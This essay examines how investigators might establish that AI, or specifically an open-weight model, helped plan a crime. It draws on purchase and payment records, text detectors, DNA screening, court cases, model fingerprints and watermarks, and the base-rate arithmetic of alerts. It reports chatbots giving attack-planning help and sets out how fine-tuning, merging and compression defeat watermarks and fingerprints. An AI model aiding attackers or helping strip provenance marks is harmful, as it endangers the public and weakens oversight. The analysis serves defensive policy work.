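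A count of deepfake reports, if one appears, would have the same limits as these counts. About 1,300 institutions filed the scam reports (Greig (2026), *Treasury urges banks to file cyber scam reports*), while FinCEN has some 335,000 registered filers of all kinds. Several institutions may report the same scam, and some reports concern attempts that failed. The reporting habits of a few large banks can also sway a total. In a FinCEN study of health care fraud, two banks had filed 29 percent of the reports (National Law Review (2026), *FinCEN Targets $17.5 Billion in Suspected Health Care Fraud*). An early rise could partly reflect compliance departments learning about the term, much as a new chemical law can raise the number of reports.

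The bank can apply the tag because it receives the AI's output, the fake passport, and can examine it. The bank never sees the advice a model gives Dale, so it couldn't apply a similar tag to his purchases.

### Scammers who pay for AI

Blockchains, the public ledgers of cryptocurrency payments, can sometimes show that a criminal paid for AI. They list the sending and receiving wallets but not their owners' names. Tracing companies work out which wallets belong to scams, exchanges and other services by combining victims' reports, police information and patterns of transfers.

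Chainalysis, one of the largest of these companies, looked for payments from scam wallets to vendors of AI tools, such as software for swapping faces in video, in a January 2026 analysis. It found that scams with such payments took in an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for those without.

The payment is better evidence of AI use than anything on Dale's card statement, but the comparison doesn't show that AI made the scams more profitable. Large criminal operations can afford more software, so the bigger scams may have bought more of everything. Some scams in the second group may also have used AI without leaving a link, because they paid by card or ran a free open model. A vendor's software could contain an open model, which the payment wouldn't reveal.

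Chainalysis sells tracing tools to banks and governments, so it benefits when customers worry about AI fraud. Outsiders can check the transfers on the public ledger, but they mostly have to trust the company about who owns the wallets.

### Civitai

In 2025, payment companies pressured Civitai, a site where people share open image-generation models and small add-on files that teach a model a new style or subject. Many of the files were for making sexual images, and some imitated real people. Visitors could download models for free and run them on their own computers, or pay Civitai to generate images on its servers.

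In April 2025, Civitai tightened its content rules under pressure from payment companies. In May it banned models that imitated real people, and on 23 May its card processor stopped handling payments for the site. Civitai said the processor stopped because it objected to AI sites that allowed adult content, not because of anything particular users had done. The company looked for other ways to take payments, including cryptocurrency.

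The payment processor could make Civitai change its rules or lose income, a choice the developers of the underlying models could not impose once their weights were public. But this leverage depended on the site's need for revenue and didn't extend to people who had already downloaded the files.

The processor had much less to offer as a source of evidence. It could have listed who paid Civitai, how much and when, but that list would not have separated people making landscapes from people making fake nudes of a classmate. Only Civitai, which had the images on its servers, could match them to an account. Someone who downloaded a free model and used it at home might not appear in the processor's files.

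When the payment processor cut off Civitai, it also stopped recording payments to the site. Payments from customers who switched to cryptocurrency appeared on a public ledger, but without the name and billing address that came with a card payment.

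## How can investigators tell that AI helped?

To find out whether a model helped Dale, investigators can look for traces of it in his orders or find his conversations with it. The orders are harder to use because, apart from a possible payment to an AI company, nothing in his suppliers' files mentions AI directly. Investigators who rely on these files have to infer its use from what he bought and how he wrote.

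### Signs in the order

A sign of AI use is informative only if it is more common among people whom AI helped than among everyone else. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, expresses this as

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × (how often the sign appears with AI help ÷ how often it appears without)

Early software for spotting AI-written text would have been a poor way to check Dale's emails to the DNA company. OpenAI withdrew its detector in July 2023, having reported that it caught 26 percent of AI-written passages and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human ones. That year Liang and colleagues found, in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 percent of essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. This bias would be a serious flaw when checking emails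 to DNA companies, which have customers all over the world.

Some newer detectors are much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and one free one. The best, Pangram, wrongly flagged no more than 0.5 percent of human passages and caught nearly all the AI-written ones.

But even a perfect detector would only show that a model wrote the email, and plenty of harmless customers use one to tidy up their English. Suppose, using invented figures, that the investigator initially thinks it 40 percent likely that AI helped with Dale's plan, which is odds of 0.67. Suppose also that 80 percent of people who plan with a model use one for their emails, compared with 50 percent of other people. Finding that a model wrote the email would raise the odds to 0.67 × (0.8 ÷ 0.5), or 1.07, and the probability to 52 percent. This is weak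 evidence, and it gets weaker as more people write with AI.

An order that seems beyond the buyer's training is a slightly more useful clue. If Dale has never studied biology and asks for exactly the right version of a gene, he probably had help. That help could have come from a model, but also from a textbook, a video or a friend with a degree. The DNA company's customer check might reveal the mismatch, but a shop that sells him solvent won't know what he studied. The mismatch is a good reason to question Dale, but it isn't enough to conclude that he used AI.

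Unusual combinations of items are also ambiguous, since a model that has learned from published methods will mostly recommend the usual things. The model's mistakes might be better evidence. Language models sometimes invent references, and they could invent catalogue numbers too. If Dale asked a supplier for a product that had never existed, or sent an email that began with a chatbot's offer to make it sound more polite, the supplier would have much better evidence of AI use than any detector could provide. But staff would have to recognise the mistake and keep the message, and chemical suppliers have no general duty to keep their correspondence.

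### Sequences that look machine-designed

A DNA order can itself contain AI output. Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data, and some of them propose proteins that don't exist in nature. A customer can then order DNA that encodes one of these proteins. If a protein has no close natural relative, that is a clue that somebody used software to design it.

A DNA sequence not found in nature doesn't prove that AI helped, because scientists were designing new proteins with older kinds of software two decades ago, and they routinely rewrite natural genes so that a particular cell can use them. It's also a poor clue to bad intentions. The doctoral student working on a vaccine is more likely than Dale to use a protein design tool, since she knows how to test the results.

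Most of the accuracy figures for screening measure how well software detects dangerous sequences, not whether it can tell that AI designed them. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) tested the screening software that DNA companies use on AI-redesigned versions of proteins of concern. After fixes, the software flagged about 97 percent of the redesigned sequences most likely to work. That figure doesn't show that the software could tell AI had redesigned them, and a company that got an alert would have a record of the match but not of how the sequence was designed.

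*SafeBench-Seq* (2025) likewise estimates how likely a protein is to be hazardous, using simple classifiers that run without a GPU. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) argues that software may not do even this reliably, because whether a protein is harmful depends on factors current models don't capture, such as what it does inside a particular cell. The paper tested models that predict which proteins bind to each other, and they did especially badly on proteins from viruses. There seems to be no comparable, well-tested way to estimate whether a sequence sent to a DNA company came from AI.

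Watermarks would avoid the guesswork. A watermark is a hidden pattern that a tool adds to its output so that someone with the right key can recognise it later. *FoldMark* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds one to the three-dimensional structures that protein design models produce, and recovered it almost perfectly in tests. But a DNA company receives a DNA sequence, so it would first have to work out the protein's shape, and then need the key for every tool a customer might have used.

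The larger difficulty is that popular design tools such as RFdiffusion are free to download, and a user can run a version that adds no watermark. A watermark could therefore show that a sequence came from a particular tool, but its absence would not rule that tool out.

### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

Investigators have established AI use in several criminal cases, and the two best known in the United States date from early 2025.

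On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas and shot himself. Six days later, police announced that he had used generative AI, including ChatGPT, to help plan the attack (Associated Press, *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan*, 2025). The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that he had asked his questions on 27 December, the day before he rented the vehicle.

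The police had the Las Vegas Cybertruck bomber's laptop, phone and watch, and OpenAI said it was working with them, so they might have been able to get his ChatGPT questions from either his devices or the company. They learned of some purchases from his own notes. One on his phone, in effect a diary of his preparations, mentioned buying guns, according to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*. The truck also contained consumer fireworks, which a shop would have had little reason to report.

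Guy Edward Bartkus died on 17 May 2025 when he set off a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The following month prosecutors charged Daniel Park, whom Bartkus knew from fringe online forums, with supplying him with an explosives precursor. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* describes records from an AI chat application that showed Bartkus researching explosions three days before Park came to stay with him in January. NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) noted that officials did not name the application. The FBI said that Bartkus had looked up related information on his phone.

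The purchases had gone on for much longer. AM 920 The Answer's *Man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* reports that Park ordered online from October 2022 to May 2025, and OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025) also describes years of stocking up. No public account mentions a seller or a bank flagging the purchases in that time, and most sellers in the United States would have had no legal duty to do so. Park died in custody in June 2025, so the allegations were never tested at trial.

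Investigators would have struggled to find AI use through purchases in this case, because Park did much of the buying and the chat records concerned Bartkus. Even if a seller had reported Park in 2023 and the FBI had searched everything he owned, it would not have found Bartkus's questions, which came two years later.

### Other cases from 2025 and 2026

Since the start of 2025, at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America have involved generative AI, according to *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), an analysis by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague. Generative AI has also been involved in ordinary crimes. The table lists eight cases in which police, prosecutors or an AI company have commented on the use of AI.

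| Case | AI tool reported | How the AI use came to light | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas explosion, January 2025 | ChatGPT and others | Police investigation, with his devices and OpenAI's help available | After the attack |
| Florida State University shooting, April 2025 | ChatGPT | OpenAI found the suspect's account and told police | After the attack |
| Palm Springs bombing, May 2025 | Unnamed chat application | Records from the application | After the attack |
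| Alleged poisoning in Charlotte, 2025 | ChatGPT | Police affidavit; the husband also found a handwritten note | After he fell ill |
| Killing of two students in Florida, April 2026 | ChatGPT | Questions quoted in a court filing | After the deaths |
| Threat to kill an ex-girlfriend, New York, spring 2026 | ChatGPT | OpenAI flagged the conversations and told the FBI | Before any attack |
| Alleged Paris plot, May 2026 | Not named | Not disclosed | Before any attack |
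| Alleged Montreal school plot, August 2026 | Not named | Not disclosed | Before any attack |

The New York case is the clearest example of a timely warning. According to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT* (2026), a 25-year-old man described his plans to ChatGPT over several weeks. OpenAI passed two months of conversations to the FBI, which made sure the woman involved was safe and arrested him in May. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation. The warning came from the company that hosted the model and did not depend on any purchase.

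OpenAI looked for the Florida State shooting suspect's account after hearing news of the attack, according to *ChatGPT Allegedly Advised Florida Gunman Where and When to Shoot Last Year* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Police said the gun belonged to his stepmother, a sheriff's deputy, so a search for recent gun purchases in his name would have missed it. In the case of the two murdered students, *OpenAI faces criminal investigation after murder suspect asked ChatGPT* (Thubron, 2026) quotes questions that prosecutors say the accused typed in the days around the deaths. That account does not involve purchases either.

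In Charlotte, North Carolina, police accused a woman of drugging her husband's drinks. She had asked ChatGPT about poisons, according to an officer's affidavit cited in The Independent's *North Carolina woman accused of using ChatGPT to research deadly drugs*. Her husband says he found a note in her handwriting with a reminder to clear her conversations and log out of ChatGPT. Prosecutors dropped the charges in April 2026 for insufficient evidence, and the husband sued OpenAI that November, according to Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband, lawsuit against OpenAI*. His complaint includes screenshots of the alleged conversations. A record that someone asked about poison does not prove that she gave it to anyone, and the evidence of AI use in this case was apparently stronger than the evidence of the crime.

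No public account of the eight cases mentions a purchase that raised an alarm beforehand. Where the source of the AI evidence is known, it was the user's conversations or something the user wrote, and it mostly came to light after the harm. That fits what the suppliers' files contain, but eight cases are too few to be conclusive. The Paris and Montreal plots might be exceptions, because police stepped in early and have not explained what alerted them. NDTV's *How Terrorist Groups Are Using AI To Plan Attacks And Make Bombs* reports only that investigators believe AI helped the man arrested over the Paris plot.

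The cases are also a skewed sample. They became public because an attack happened or an AI company had logs to hand over, so the sample overrepresents hosted services such as ChatGPT. If a supplier's tip led the police to a man like Dale and they never searched his laptop, his case would not appear in any list of AI-assisted crimes.

Purchase records become more useful once police have a suspect. In *United States v. Phillips* (2025), a federal explosives case with no reported AI use, investigators recovered a homemade device in September 2024. They then searched the suspect's bank records, found payments to companies that sell explosives precursors and asked those companies what he had bought. The purchases dated back to January, but no one had asked about them until the device was found.

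### Consulted or decisive?

After the Las Vegas explosion, the sheriff said that ChatGPT had helped Livelsberger build his device. OpenAI replied that the model had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings, according to CBS News. Both statements can be true, because the sheriff was describing what Livelsberger consulted and OpenAI was suggesting that he could have managed without it.

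Chat logs can prove that a person asked AI for help. The AI made a difference if, without it, the attempt would have failed, done less damage, come later or never happened. Showing this requires evidence of what the person would have known and done without a model.

Investigators first need the full conversation, because a question alone doesn't show whether the model answered or refused. They then have to compare the answer with what the person did. If Dale's model recommended one method and he used another, its advice probably didn't matter much. They also need his search history, books, training and purchase dates. A supplier's records can provide those dates, which the chat logs can't. If Dale ordered his chemical in March and first asked a model about it in May, the model didn't give him the idea.

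On this test the Palm Springs evidence is mixed. Park had been buying the precursor for more than two years before the January 2025 conversation, so the AI did not introduce the pair to it. According to the Justice Department, the two men also ran experiments in Bartkus's garage during Park's stay, and they may have learned from those. The chat could still have improved the bomb. To find out, an investigator would have to compare the application's answers with any notes the men kept of their earlier attempts.

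Counts of cases usually don't separate attacks where AI was used from attacks where it made a difference. The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) describes a Tech Against Terrorism report that identified 30 cases of AI assistance, with a combined death toll of more than 70. One is the car bomb near Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025, where the plotters' engineer had reportedly researched explosives with ChatGPT and YouTube. The total doesn't show how many of the victims would have died anyway if the attackers had used only other sources, such as YouTube.

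A controlled comparison could answer this for a group of people, though not for any one of them. Researchers would give similar volunteers a safe stand-in task, let half of them use a model, and compare how many succeed. If the model never spoils an attempt that would otherwise have worked, then

share of AI-assisted successes that needed the AI = (success rate with AI − success rate without) ÷ success rate with AI

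If 30 percent of volunteers succeed with a model and 24 percent succeed without one, the model accounts for 0.06 ÷ 0.30, or 20 percent, of the successes among those who used it. The other 80 percent of those who succeeded with it would have succeeded anyway. These numbers are made up, and the real ones will depend heavily on the task and on how much the volunteers already know.

Official tests have not yet compared people using AI with people working without it. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that four popular chatbots had given its investigators information that could help plan an attack. Anthropic objected that GAO had no comparison group working without AI, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO agreed that a comparison would be useful but said it was outside the scope of the work,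 as IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports. Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark is meant to score answers by how much they add to an ordinary web search, but it measures only what a model writes, not what someone could do with the answer.

The best evidence so far that AI changed what attackers did may be their own testimony. The researcher Antonia Juelich interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, who told her that major AI systems had helped them make deadlier bombs, use captured weapons and study failed attacks. "Trial and error can kill you," one former commander said in Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026). "AI gives you accuracy." These people remembered working without AI, so they could describe the difference it made, which a chat log doesn't show. But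 they were recalling events from years earlier, and an outsider can't easily check whether their bombs improved because of AI or because of practice.

Some of the advice was bad. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes how one faction used AI to copy a motorcycle jump from a film so that its fighters could clear trenches. Eight of them made the jump, and eighteen died in training. AI clearly made a difference there, but the formula above would not have counted it, because it assumes that a model never makes things worse.

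## How can they tell that the model was an open one?

Suppose the police have established that a model helped Dale. They still have to work out whether he ran an open-weight model himself or used a hosted service. They can examine his devices, cloud rentals and downloads, or ask the companies behind closed models whether he was a customer. If they have something the model wrote, they can also try to work out which model wrote it.

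### Files on a seized device

The laptop is the best place to start. Anyone who runs a model at home needs its weights on the machine, and even a small model takes up several gigabytes. Customers of a closed model never receive its weights, so a weights file is close to proof that Dale had an open one. The police will usually also find the program that runs the model, which may have saved his conversations. To prove that he used the model for his plan, they need those conversations, or at least dates showing that he ran it before he ordered the chemical.

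Investigators can find out which open model it is by comparing the file's hash, a short code calculated from every byte, with the hash of the file the developer published. A match identifies the exact version. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so the comparison fails if somebody has fine-tuned the model or compressed it to run on a home computer.

Model fingerprints are more tolerant of such changes. A developer can plant one before release by training the model to give a particular odd answer to a secret prompt. An investigator who gets the prompt from the developer can then enter it into the seized model and check for that answer. Other methods compare how the seized model and a known one process the same inputs. They don't need a planted fingerprint, but they do require the weights of both models.

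Researchers invented fingerprints mostly to catch companies that copy other companies' models, and they disagree about how well fingerprints planted in a model survive fine-tuning. In tests for *DNF* (2026), further fine-tuning cut recognition to 0 percent for one older method, while another stayed at 100 percent. *KinGuard* (2026) also reports that fine-tuning completely erased one older method's fingerprint, but it found what appears to be a version of the 100 percent method unreliable. Each paper proposes its own fingerprint, which does better. Methods that plant nothing may be sturdier. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that heavy fine-tuning could weaken fingerprints based on the weights themselves, but its own method, which follows the model's computation, still matched fine-tuned copies to their parent almost perfectly.

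Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, a review from the UK AI Security Institute and MIT of the technical questions that laws on sexual abuse imagery raise. They call fingerprinting methods "nascent" and say nobody has studied their reliability at scale. This may not matter much to the police, since the weights file already shows that Dale had an open model. But a government that wants to know whether a particular release did harm would need the fingerprint to work.

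### Rentals and downloads

If the police find no model on the laptop, Dale may have run one on rented GPUs. The cloud provider's records usually don't name the model, but they can show that he rented eight GPUs the week before he placed his orders. People who ask a hosted model for advice don't need to rent GPUs, so the rental makes an open model more likely. But the timing alone doesn't prove that he used one. The doctoral student might have rented hers to run a protein design tool and asked ChatGPT about her reagents the same evening. An investigator who relied on the matching dates would wrongly conclude that she had used an open model for advice.

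Dale probably got the model from a hosting site. According to Mai and colleagues, these sites record how often people download a model, which base model the uploader says it came from, and any example images the uploader adds. None of these records show who downloaded it. Some developers, however, ask people for contact details and agreement to a set of rules before the download starts, which gives them a list of names. A hosting site may also keep account details and internet addresses, as many websites do, and police who had a suspect and a rough date could ask for them.

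Developers lose track of who has a model when somebody copies the file. Anyone with an account can upload the model again under a new name, and the copy's download count starts at zero. The uploader also fills in the base model, and can leave it out or get it wrong. As an invented example, if 10,000 people gave a developer their names to download a model and another 50,000 downloaded copies, the developer's list would cover one user in six. Dale is more likely to be among the 50,000 if he wants a model that never refuses, because a stranger will probably have made and uploaded that version.

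Some copies are shared outside the hosting sites. Mai and colleagues list file-sharing sites, private forums and messaging channels as places where the signals disappear. A friend could also give Dale the file on a memory stick.

### Asking the closed providers

Police could ask OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other AI companies whether Dale had an account. If every company said no, they would conclude that he had used an open model.

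But a company can only search for the details that the police give it. If Dale signed up under another name, the company will truthfully reply that it has no such customer. Some chatbots don't require an account. Others reach people through another firm's app, so the model's developer has an account for the app but not for Dale.

The police also can't be sure that they have asked every service. New ones appear all the time, and a foreign one may ignore the request. If Dale used an open model through a hosting company such as Together AI, a log of his use may exist, but police who wrote only to the developers of closed models would miss it.

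Even a thorough search changes the odds very little. Suppose the investigators begin by thinking an open model and a closed one equally likely. Suppose also that their search would find an account for 60 percent of people who had planned with a closed model, and for 50 percent of those who had planned with an open one, because many of them have a ChatGPT account for other things. If the search finds nothing, then

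odds that the model was open = 1 × (0.5 ÷ 0.4) = 1.25

which is a probability of about 56 percent. The figures are made up, but the result will be similar whenever hosted accounts are common among both groups.

The police can learn little from finding an account unless the company still has the conversations. If those include the plan, the police know that a closed model helped, but not that it was the only one, since people often use several tools, as the Las Vegas bomber did. Dale might have asked ChatGPT first, got a refusal and switched to an open model at home, in which case the refused question would be the only trace outside his laptop.

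### Which model wrote the text?

Police may have some of the model's writing without having the model. Dale might have printed its instructions, or pasted a paragraph into an email to the DNA company.

Models have habits of style that other models have become good at recognising. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the best current models could name the company behind a text, using stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models made by 11 companies. Two of the models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, were right for 98 percent of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35 percent of those from the other eight companies. They usually mistook the writing of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, for Claude's, and that of Alibaba's Qwen models for GPT's.

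This error is awkward for an investigator because it makes open models look closed. Desai and colleagues suggest that it may come from distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) found evidence that distillation leaves traces of the "teacher" model. They tested their attribution tool on text from models that others had distilled from a known teacher, and it identified the right teacher every time. If a tool finds Claude's habits in Dale's email, the email may therefore have come from an open model that learned them from Claude.

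Ko and colleagues also tested their tool, which chooses among five families of models, on kinds of text and model versions it had not been trained on. It was right 99.7 percent of the time on familiar kinds of text and versions, 98 percent on new kinds of text, 84 percent on newer versions of the same families, and 74 percent with both changes at once. A detective's evidence will usually involve both changes, since these tools are not trained on texts such as bomb-making notes and companies release new versions every few months. The tool also has to pick one of its five families, so it would misattribute a text from any other model. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) cites recent results in which attribution did not always carry over from one language to another.

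Naming the right company may not answer the question either, because "OpenAI wrote this" fits both OpenAI's open models and its closed ones.

### Text watermarks

A watermark could provide firmer evidence. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and then picking one. To watermark the text, a company slightly raises the probability of tokens on a secret list, and a detector later checks whether those tokens appear more often than expected. A hosted service can do this while the model is writing. Someone running an open model can skip this step, so the developer has to build the watermark into the weights.

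Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, do this by changing only the last layer of the model. To check a text, the developer calculates

score = average over all tokens of log(probability under the marked model ÷ probability under the original model)

If the marked model gives a word a probability of 12 percent and the original gives it 10 percent, that word scores log(1.2), or about 0.18. A high average score across the text suggests that the marked model wrote it.

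The detector needs both versions of the model, and the developer keeps the original private to protect the mark. An investigator therefore depends on the developer, who may be in another country. The method also doesn't work for models whose original weights are already public. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that their score is not a formal statistical test, because its usual value on unmarked text varies with who or what wrote it. An expert witness couldn't use it to calculate a reliable chance of error.

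Watermarks of this kind have improved, though most of the good results come from the inventors of the methods. In early 2025, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues tested the existing methods in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* and found that none was durable under common modifications to the models. Later that year, *OpenMarkX* reported detecting 70 percent of marked text after a little fine-tuning and 37 percent after more, at a setting that would wrongly flag 5 percent of unmarked text. *MarkTune* (2025) claimed to keep substantial detection power after a similar amount of fine-tuning.

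OpenStamp still works very well after the compression that is common in home use. In its inventors' tests, it also detected all the marked news-style text after the model was fine-tuned to follow instructions. But it detected only about 70 percent of the model's answers to instructions, which are what Dale's model would have written.

Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026), in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, tested the same method on shorter passages and got worse results. The detector still caught 86 to 95 percent of marked texts after the model was compressed or had some weights removed. After light fine-tuning, it caught 29 percent with one model and 12 percent with another. It raised no false alarms on 500 texts from each unmarked original model, so a positive result may be useful even when a negative one means little.

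People can also remove a watermark by accident. Hobbyists often merge two models by combining their weights, and *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) warns that this alone may erase the watermark. It proposes a training method to prevent that. Tse and colleagues treat the weakness as a risk of open release in its own right, because it makes the source harder to find after an incident.

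### Image abuse

Tracing is most advanced for images, particularly sexual images made without the consent of the people they show. Offenders often share these images, so investigators may have the model's output before they know who made it. The images also tend to come from a small number of popular open models and their many variants. Mai and colleagues cite a study that found 35,000 publicly hosted variants that could produce non-consensual images of particular people.

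Some developers watermark the images their models produce. If police find a watermarked image on a seized device, the mark shows which model produced it. Together with other clues, it can help them decide whether the device's owner made the image or only downloaded it. The difference matters in English law, which makes it an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent but not to possess one. Research is divided on whether these watermarks survive fine-tuning.

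When an image has no watermark, software can look for traces left by a particular model. Dayal, Garg and Sen (2026), in *Intra-Architecture Source Attribution for Stable Diffusion*, tested this on ten versions of one open model, Stable Diffusion XL. They generated 140,000 images and trained a classifier to identify which version made each one. It was right for 99 percent of images from the kinds of prompt it had trained on. For unfamiliar kinds of prompt, it was right for 89 percent of images overall, but only 70.5 percent for one version. Guessing would have been right 10 percent of the time, so the versions do leave detectable traces.

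The classifier can only choose from its ten versions, while the hosting sites have thousands. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) describes this as the difference between closed-set methods and open-set ones, which must also recognise images from unknown models. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (Cheung, Dantam and colleagues, 2026) addresses a version of the open-set problem with a method that tests whether an image service is using a known base model, an adaptation of it or something unrelated, without a list of candidates. In a small test with five adaptations and five unrelated models, the method was very good at telling the base model from its adaptations and less good at recognising unrelated models. But it needs the service to produce many images from the same prompt, so police would need access to the running model, and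 one picture from a victim's inbox wouldn't be enough.

A social platform may also have compressed that picture, and *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026) shows that such processing can obscure the differences that attribution relies on to tell sources apart.

With a clean image and a short list of candidate models, investigators have a good chance of naming the open model and may be able to name the variant. They are much less likely to identify a variant they have never seen, or to explain which part mattered when someone has combined a general model with a small add-on file. The model's name also does not show where it ran. It may have run on the offender's computer or on the servers of a site like Civitai, which would have a user account linked to the image.

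### Starting without a suspect

Most of these routes start with a suspect's name, and none can be used to monitor misuse. Police need to know about Dale before they can search his laptop or ask a chatbot company about his account. They could ask a cloud provider for everyone who rented GPUs in a given week, but they would get a list of thousands of customers with no hint of which one to look at.

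Download records look more promising, because a hosting site can count downloads without first suspecting anybody. A sudden rise for one altered model would be useful to know about. But the count includes researchers and curious people as well as people like Dale, and a developer's list of names would include the doctoral student if she had signed up for the same model.

Without a suspect, investigators can trace only output to a model. A developer that watermarks its model's images can search for them online and learn how much abusive material people have shared from it, but Mai and colleagues note that this misses what people create in private. Advice on buying a chemical would normally stay on Dale's screen, where no detector could check it.

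## What does an alert prove, and what does silence prove?

A government watching for misuse normally starts without a suspect. It has the reports companies send, or a year in which none of those reports led to anyone like Dale. It can easily misread either, because people like Dale are so rare among customers.

### A thousand false reports

The positive predictive value (PPV) of a report is the share of reports that concern a real threat. In words, Bayes' rule gives it as

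PPV = true reports ÷ (true reports + false reports)

and in symbols as

PPV = p·s ÷ [p·s + (1 − p)·f]

where p is the share of orders that are malicious, s is the chance that a company reports a malicious order, and f is the chance that it reports an innocent one.

Suppose DNA companies receive a million orders a year, of which 10 are malicious. They report 80 percent of the malicious orders and only 0.1 percent of the innocent ones. (These numbers, like all the worked examples below unless a source is named, are invented.)

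| | Orders | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | 8 |
| Innocent | 999,990 | about 1,000 |

Eight of the 1,008 reports, or 0.8 percent, are real. The share is this low because innocent orders outnumber malicious ones by 100,000 to one, even though the companies' checks are very good by most standards.

The share of reports that are real depends heavily on the number of malicious orders, which nobody knows. If there were one a year, about one report in 1,250 would be real. If there were 100, the share would be 7 percent. Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist who studies terrorism, estimates that Western countries produce about three new "global neojihadis" per 100 million people a year (Sageman (2021), in *The Implication of Terrorism's Extremely Low Base Rate*). At that rate, a country of 330 million would have about ten, and few of them would try to buy DNA. His figure covers only one kind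 of terrorism, but it suggests that ten malicious DNA orders a year is a high guess. Actual flag rates for DNA orders are unpublished. In the old bank survey, 4 percent of suspicious activity reports led to a police inquiry, but an inquiry is a looser standard than a real threat.

A report that is probably wrong can still be useful. It raises the chance that an order is malicious from one in 100,000 to one in 126, and police can look into a thousand orders more easily than a million. But a government that counted all 1,008 reports as attempts would overstate the number of attempts by a factor of 126. Counting them all as open-model misuse would be a much larger overstatement. If AI helped in 40 percent of real attempts and the model was open in half of those, as in the earlier made-up figures, fewer than two of the 1,008 reports would concern an open model.

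The same report means far more about somebody the police already suspect. Suppose a friend of Dale's has told them about his plans, and they think it 10 percent likely that he is serious, which is odds of one to nine. A malicious order is 800 times as likely as an innocent one to produce a report (0.8 ÷ 0.001), so

odds after the report = (1 ÷ 9) × 800 ≈ 89

or about 99 percent. This works only if the friend's tip and the report are separate pieces of information. If the friend became worried because Dale had mentioned the DNA company's questions, the police would be counting part of the same evidence twice.

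### A second check

Suppose a second check of the 1,008 reported orders flags 80 percent of the malicious ones and 1 percent of the innocent ones. About 6.4 malicious orders and 10 innocent ones remain flagged, so the PPV rises from 0.8 percent to 39 percent. However, the two checks together miss 3.6 of the 10 malicious orders, while the first check alone missed two.

This calculation assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that an innocent customer who fails the first is no more likely than anyone else to fail the second. Often they aren't. The first check might report people who order a sequence of concern and whose employer the company can't confirm. The second might be to ask a bank whether the customer receives a regular salary from a known institution. Somebody who has just founded a biotech start-up could fail both for the same reason. If 30 percent of the innocent people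 who failed the first check also fail the second, 300 false reports remain and the PPV is only 2 percent, even if the second check is wrong about just 1 percent of customers in general.

This is a problem for anyone combining the records of Dale's four companies. The doctoral student's project required her to rent GPUs, order a gene and buy a reagent, so finding her in three databases adds much less evidence than three independent checks would. A call to her supervisor would add more, because it would turn out differently for an honest student than for a man with an invented thesis.

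Screeners could also improve the figure by exempting known researchers. Hovde and colleagues suggest that the US government share its list of institutions registered to work with dangerous pathogens, so that screeners could identify researchers who have already shown a legitimate reason. If that removed half the false reports, the PPV would roughly double, to 1.6 percent. But it would also exempt any insider who meant harm, and the people in Anthropic's five cases were working scientists.

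Repeated checks on the same person waste effort too. Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, studied how to choose people for extra screening when some are more likely than others to be dangerous. Even if those probabilities are perfectly accurate, checking people in proportion to them finds the offender no faster than picking at random, because screeners keep returning to the same high-probability innocent people (abstract reprinted in Schneier (2010), *More Research on the Effectiveness of Terrorist Profiling*). The best strategy checks people in proportion to the square root of their probability, so someone 100 times as likely to be dangerous gets ten times as many checks.

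The result applies to screeners who keep no record of whom they have cleared. If a DNA company does keep one, the student's fifth order for the same virus gene need not take as much work to check as her first. But someone then has to make sure that nobody uses the company's file on her for anything else.

### The quarrel over data mining

Counter-terrorism officials had this argument after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when American agencies considered searching large databases for signs of planned attacks. Jonas and Harper (2006) made the best-known objection in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They repeated the law professor Jeffrey Rosen's calculation that a system with 99 percent accuracy, searching nearly 300 million people for the 19 hijackers, would name about three million suspects.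 They also argued that attacks are too rare and too varied for software to learn what preparation looks like, whereas card companies can learn from thousands of known frauds a year.

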